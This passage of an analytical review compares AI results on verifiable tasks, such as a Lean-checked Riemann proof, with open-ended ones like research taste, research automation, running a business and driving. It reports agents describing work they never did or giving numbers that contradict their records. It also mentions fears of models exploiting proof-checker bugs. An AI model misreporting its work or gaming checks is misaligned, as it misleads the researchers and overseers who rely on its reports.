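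The Foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it will focus on the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas and not just the use of known ones. Such a test will be harder to mark because a good invention may be one that its designers never thought of, whereas the designers of ARC-AGI-3 knew what counted as winning in every game.

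## Work whose goals and tests of success are not fixed

A problem can be very hard and still be precisely stated. Mathematicians spent 167 years failing to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but they always knew that success meant a valid proof of one particular statement. Planning a wedding is much easier, but the problem is badly defined. The couple may not know what they want until they see it, a cousin may refuse to sit near her father, and nobody can check the result against a specification. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) raises the possibility that AI models can solve the toughest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. Results on ARC-AGI-3 can't show whether this is true, because the designers of its games fixed the rules and goals in advance.

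### The Riemann hypothesis

The hypothesis concerns the zeta function. For numbers greater than 1, it is the endless sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians have a standard way of extending the Riemann zeta function to every complex number except 1. (A complex number has a real part and an imaginary part.) The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly ½. The positions of these other zeros determine how closely mathematicians can estimate the number of primes below a given size.

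On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes at length from Alpöge's letter about how they worked. Alpöge supplied the approach, which was to combine two quite different ideas that already worked together in a simplified setting, and he steered the work to a similar situation in the real problem. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

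Alpöge gives one example for other mathematicians. An older proof of a related result relies on multiplicity, which roughly means counting the same zero several times, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. The new proof imitates multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Claude suggested that for a sum over the numbers up to *X*, the chain should have √*X* links, so a sum up to a million would need a thousand. Alpöge says that Claude, not he, was the expert in some of this mathematics. His timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November, less than six weeks. Shortly before the announcement, the forecast on the site Metaculus was still 2035.

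The goal and the test of success were fixed from the start, but the relevant facts were not. Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, had said in March that mathematicians prize the problem partly because a solution would probably need a new type of mathematics or a connection between previously unconnected areas. Fodor thought that computation couldn't explain how people find such connections. Alpöge chose the direction, but Claude still did much of the selecting, across an enormous subject. Mistakes about what is relevant also do little harm in mathematics, because a useless idea only wastes time and a wrong one eventually fails to produce a proof.

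### What a proof checker settles

Alpöge released 17 million lines of code instead of a conventional paper. The code is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. Reading it at one line per second, without sleeping, would take more than six months. Language models sometimes produce convincing arguments with a mistake in the middle, so people would have had little reason to believe a proof of that length without a checker.

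A checker doesn't remove the need for human judgement, though. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematicians learning Lean, uses Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. Someone might state the theorem in Lean as the claim that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ when *n* is at least 3 and all four are natural numbers. That claim is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any proof of it but would accept it as a well-formed statement, so a person has to notice that it isn't the theorem Fermat had in mind. The post also discusses 290 theorems that OpenAI had released with Lean code in October. In about 38 cases the code didn't state the main theorem of the paper, although OpenAI had never said that it did.

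The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers dealt with this in about a day. Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics. They confirmed four things:

1. Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had examined carefully.
2. Alpöge's code compiled without errors, and dozens of people got the same result.
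3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem he had proved was exactly the one in Mathlib.
4. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Checkers can have bugs too, and AI models had become good at finding them. Some people worried that a model might exploit a bug to avoid writing a real proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports that he had not seen a model do this unless asked to, but he had built a checker with a formal proof of its correctness. That checker was one of those that accepted Alpöge's code.

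Mathematicians knew that the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis was true well before they could explain why. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a second team, also working with Claude, cut the proof to about 76,000 lines within five days. Rubinstein's own guide for human readers had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it didn't prove. Mathematicians could be certain of the result without this understanding because the theorem's statement was so exact. A wedding planner, however detailed their reasoning, would still have to wait to see whether the guests enjoyed themselves.

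### Choosing between research proposals

Much of a researcher's skill lies in choosing what to work on, and no program can check that choice. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can make it, using 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety experiments. For each pair, the model has to identify the proposal that experienced researchers preferred. The best model agreed with the researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for experienced people.

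Tossing a coin for each pair would get 46 right on average, and 55 or more about one time in 25. Since 60 percent was the best score among several models, luck could account for much of it. Sarah Wang reran the test in November. Her paper, *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, also reports that two other new models scored close to 50 percent. These scores are roughly what guessing would produce. GPT-6.2 Astra had a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 with its provider's harness.

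The test's labels record the proposals a group of experts preferred, which may not be the ones that would have produced better results. Anthropic explains that human judgement has to serve as the right answer for the tasks that are hardest to verify. Because people often disagree, the researchers looked for cases where they agreed. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* estimated that the experts spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought that neither they nor the models had enough time or resources to form a considered opinion. These limits make the test a poor guide to the best judgement either could manage, but they don't explain why hurried experts agreed with each other so much more often than the models agreed with them.

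METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found a similar weakness in November. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Models Lag on Judgment-Heavy Tasks* (2026), METR had models design new tests of AI, and its researchers considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They were still improving exponentially on tasks that a computer can mark.

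### Research with and without a score

Agents do better when somebody has already decided what to improve and how to measure it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had agents work on ten measurable faults in small open models, such as deception and flattering users. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. People had already identified flattery as a fault and found a way to measure it.

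Giving agents a score to improve isn't always enough for them to solve an open-ended problem. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, which tests whether agents can invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. The published method, which the agents had never seen, gets a model to teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents knew what they had to improve and could run experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, but their best efforts achieved only 15 percent of the published method's gains.

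This comparison is demanding because the published method was chosen after it had succeeded, whereas many human teams that try to invent something fail. The comparison also uses only one method. Still, the result is hard to attribute to a vague goal, since the agents had a number to maximise.

The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor and his colleagues removed more of the structure. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese article whose title means roughly "Forget it, AI can't do your research yet", describes their method, called shadow evaluation:

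1. They chose two papers that people had submitted to a leading AI conference.
2. They gave an AI system the research question behind each paper. For one, it had to find a way to control a chatbot's personality precisely. For the other, it had to design a fault detector for a type of neural network.
3. The system, built around Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and $3,000 of computing for each question. It could search the internet, run experiments, create helper agents and get simulated peer reviews.
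4. The authors of the original papers marked what it wrote.

They gave it two out of six for one paper and one out of six for the other. The system did the engineering well. It ran hundreds of experiments without getting stuck in endless errors, wrote a respectable literature review, and caught some of its own fabrications. But it committed to a hypothesis too early and didn't go back when the method failed. It also reviewed its own work too leniently. When results were disappointing, it narrowed its claims until they meant very little, and it stopped with much of its time and computing budget unused.

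These are failures to solve Hamlet's problem, the question of when to stop thinking. Unlike Dennett's R2D1, which never stopped, this system stopped much too soon because its standard for a good enough result was too low.

Two papers are a small sample, and the judges had their own solutions in mind when they marked the machine's. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) uses a larger sample. Scientists at US national laboratories each contributed an unpublished idea for following up an earlier paper and the conditions a good follow-up had to meet. The subjects ranged from quantum computing to plasma physics. Nine leading agents wrote 15 papers each, and none of the 135 met all the conditions.

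That alone might only mean that the scientists were strict. More worryingly, 114 of the papers, or 84 percent, failed an honesty check, most often because an agent described work it had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records. The agents could have avoided this without scientific taste by comparing what they had written with what they had done.

Other agents have done better when the conditions encouraged checking. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment in which 936 agents from 35 laboratories shared a server for twelve weeks and reviewed one another's studies. People supplied the topics and budgets but weren't supposed to write code or edit papers. The agents kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the files they came from. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication.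 The agents checked work reliably when they ran the code, but they produced few new ideas. So the dishonesty in Welleck's results may be fairly easy to reduce, but the shortage of ideas looks harder to fix.

These studies compare machines with specialists on the specialists' own subjects, so they don't show that the agents are narrower than an ordinary person, who couldn't write a publishable paper on plasma physics either. Testing the generality objection requires a comparison with what people in general can do, and tasks like running a small shop or driving a car are closer to that.

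### Running a business

Anthropic put an agent called Claudius in charge of a real shop in an office. In the first phase, it worked alone and failed to make the business profitable. Unscrupulous customers also took advantage of Claudius. Anthropic then gave it more tools, including ones for collecting payment before ordering goods and for setting itself reminders, and a manager, a second agent that could set it targets such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss.

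Each of these changes turned part of an open problem into a closed one. It is easier to check whether Claudius sold 100 items than whether it ran a good shop. But Claudius could meet a target and still run the shop badly, for example by giving large discounts to sell 100 items, or by selling nothing to avoid every loss. The targets were supposed to replace judgement, but somebody still needs judgement to know when to ignore them.

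*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) made the test repeatable by simulating a software company for 500 days. An agent can consult the company's databases, use its management tools and read social media. It sees only part of a changing market, and the effects of its decisions arrive late and mixed together. For instance, if the agent raises prices and hires engineers in the same month, it may not be able to tell later which decision made customers leave.

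Most models went broke. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* reports that a simple set of rules with no AI beat nearly all of them. Lighthill would have recognised this result, because the people who wrote the rules had presumably put their own understanding of the business into them. The result also shows that a decent outcome was possible with very little computation. The models contained far more knowledge about business than the rules did, but they didn't use it to make good decisions.

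CEO-BENCH has a quite exact test of success, the company's bank balance, but the agent has to work out which facts are relevant. A complaint on social media could be the first sign that the product is failing or could come from one annoyed customer, and the agent has to decide which before the accounts make it obvious. Human founders often misread such signs too, so comparing the agent with people who had run the same simulated company would make the result more informative.

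### Driverless cars and closed roads

A driver has a fairly clear goal and few possible moves, but almost anything on the road might turn out to matter. Over more than 270 million miles, Waymo's driverless cars were in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026).

Driverless cars are some of the best evidence that a machine can pick out what matters in an open-ended setting. They deal with children, cyclists, double-parked vans and other people's mistakes, in more combinations than anyone could list. They don't have to solve the whole relevance problem, because a car can ignore most of what it could notice about a street, though human drivers ignore most of it too.

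In November 2026, several Waymo cars entered a construction closure on a freeway in California, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt and there were no collisions. The state barred the cars from freeways, and Waymo stopped its driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year.

A closed road is much like Turing's traffic light that showed red and green at once. Going around a stationary vehicle is often right, but not when it is a police vehicle that is there to stop you. A human driver would usually understand this without having seen it before, because people know what police officers are for and why they might block a road.

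The two records are compatible. An average over 270 million miles mostly reflects ordinary driving, so a machine can have an excellent average and still misread a rare situation that most people would understand. The average matters more for passenger safety, and *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) treats resistance to self-driving cars as an example of people blocking an improvement. But the generality objection depends more on the rare situations. Several cars made the same mistake at the same closure, which is a disadvantage of running one program across a fleet, since human drivers also misread situations but don't all misread the same one at once.

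### Whether the gap is growing

Kapoor and colleagues think there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily verified tasks and its performance on open-ended ones. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the idea that it could automate AI research. But most attempts to measure progress towards such automation, they argue, rely on tasks with easily checked answers, so the results are weak evidence about the rest of a researcher's work. In support, they cite expert reviewers' unambiguous rejection of papers that leading agents had written.

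That supports the claim that there is a gap, but it doesn't show that the gap is growing. Showing that would take at least two measurements of each kind of task at different times. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests regularly with better models, which should eventually provide those measurements.

Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, makes the best case on the other side. He accepts that AI is worse at tasks that are hard to verify but argues that it is improving at them quickly and is only a couple of years behind. In March, GPT-5.4 couldn't complete any of the tasks in a difficult test of realistic legal work. By November, GPT-6.2 could complete about 16 percent. Another test has models score more than a thousand philosophical and other conceptual arguments, and compares their scores with experts' scores. If the trend since 2023 continued, models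 would match the experts in the first half of 2028. In a third test, models design experiments to improve a system, and better designs achieve the improvement with less computing. Progress on this test sped up around the start of 2026.

Todd's examples vary in quality. He notes that books with substantial AI-generated text account for about 10 percent of book revenue, up from almost nothing in 2023, but sales show only that the writing is good enough to sell. The test of experimental design has an exact measure, so it is evidence about a verifiable part of research taste. The legal results are more convincing, although 16 percent leaves most of the work undone. Todd concedes that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than other abilities.

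His main theoretical point is that verifiability is a matter of degree. A program can mark a short piece of code in a second, while the owner of a company might have to wait 500 days to learn whether a strategy worked. The owner's result is just as real, but the program could mark 43 million pieces of code in that time. Todd thinks the usual training methods will still work on tasks that are slow to check but will take longer, and that skills learned on easily checked tasks partly carry over. Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, drew a narrower conclusion from the Riemann proof. Mowshowitz quotes his view that the methods should "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test".

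Some of the disagreement is about words. Suppose the length of verifiable tasks that models can handle doubles every four months, and open-ended tasks follow the same curve two years later. Two years is six doublings, so when models can handle verifiable tasks that take a person 64 hours, they can handle open-ended tasks that take one hour. A year later, the figures are 512 hours and eight hours. Kapoor and colleagues could call this a growing chasm because the difference has grown from 63 hours to 504, while Todd could say that open-ended work is keeping up because the delay is still two years. They disagree about substance only if the length of open-ended tasks that models can handle doubles more slowly. The TASTE rerun is a small piece of evidence that this is true of judging research proposals.

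### Feedback, capability and measurement

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, has driven much of the progress in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check each attempt. It is harder to use where nobody can say exactly what a good result is. This lack of feedback would explain why a model can help prove the Riemann hypothesis but do no better than chance at choosing between two research proposals.

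The lack of a clear measure of success can't be the whole explanation, because InnovationEval and CEO-BENCH both have clear scores and agents did badly at both. Neither gives quick feedback about particular decisions. An experiment takes time and money, and an agent can't tell from a falling bank balance which of its last fifty decisions caused the loss. In ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, the player sees the effect of every move immediately.

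Poor measurement accounts for some of the gap. TASTE is small and relies on hasty opinions, and the shadow evaluation covered two papers. But better measurement wouldn't remove failures such as a company going bankrupt or an experiment never happening.

That leaves missing capability, which is hard to separate from missing feedback because a lack of practice can cause a lack of skill. It is also hard to separate from the effect of the harness, which made a large difference to GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3. Huxiu reports that some experts expect a stricter harness to fix some of the problems in the shadow evaluation too. A harness can make an agent use its whole budget, compare its claims with its records and reconsider a failed method, but it is less obvious how a harness could supply a better hypothesis.
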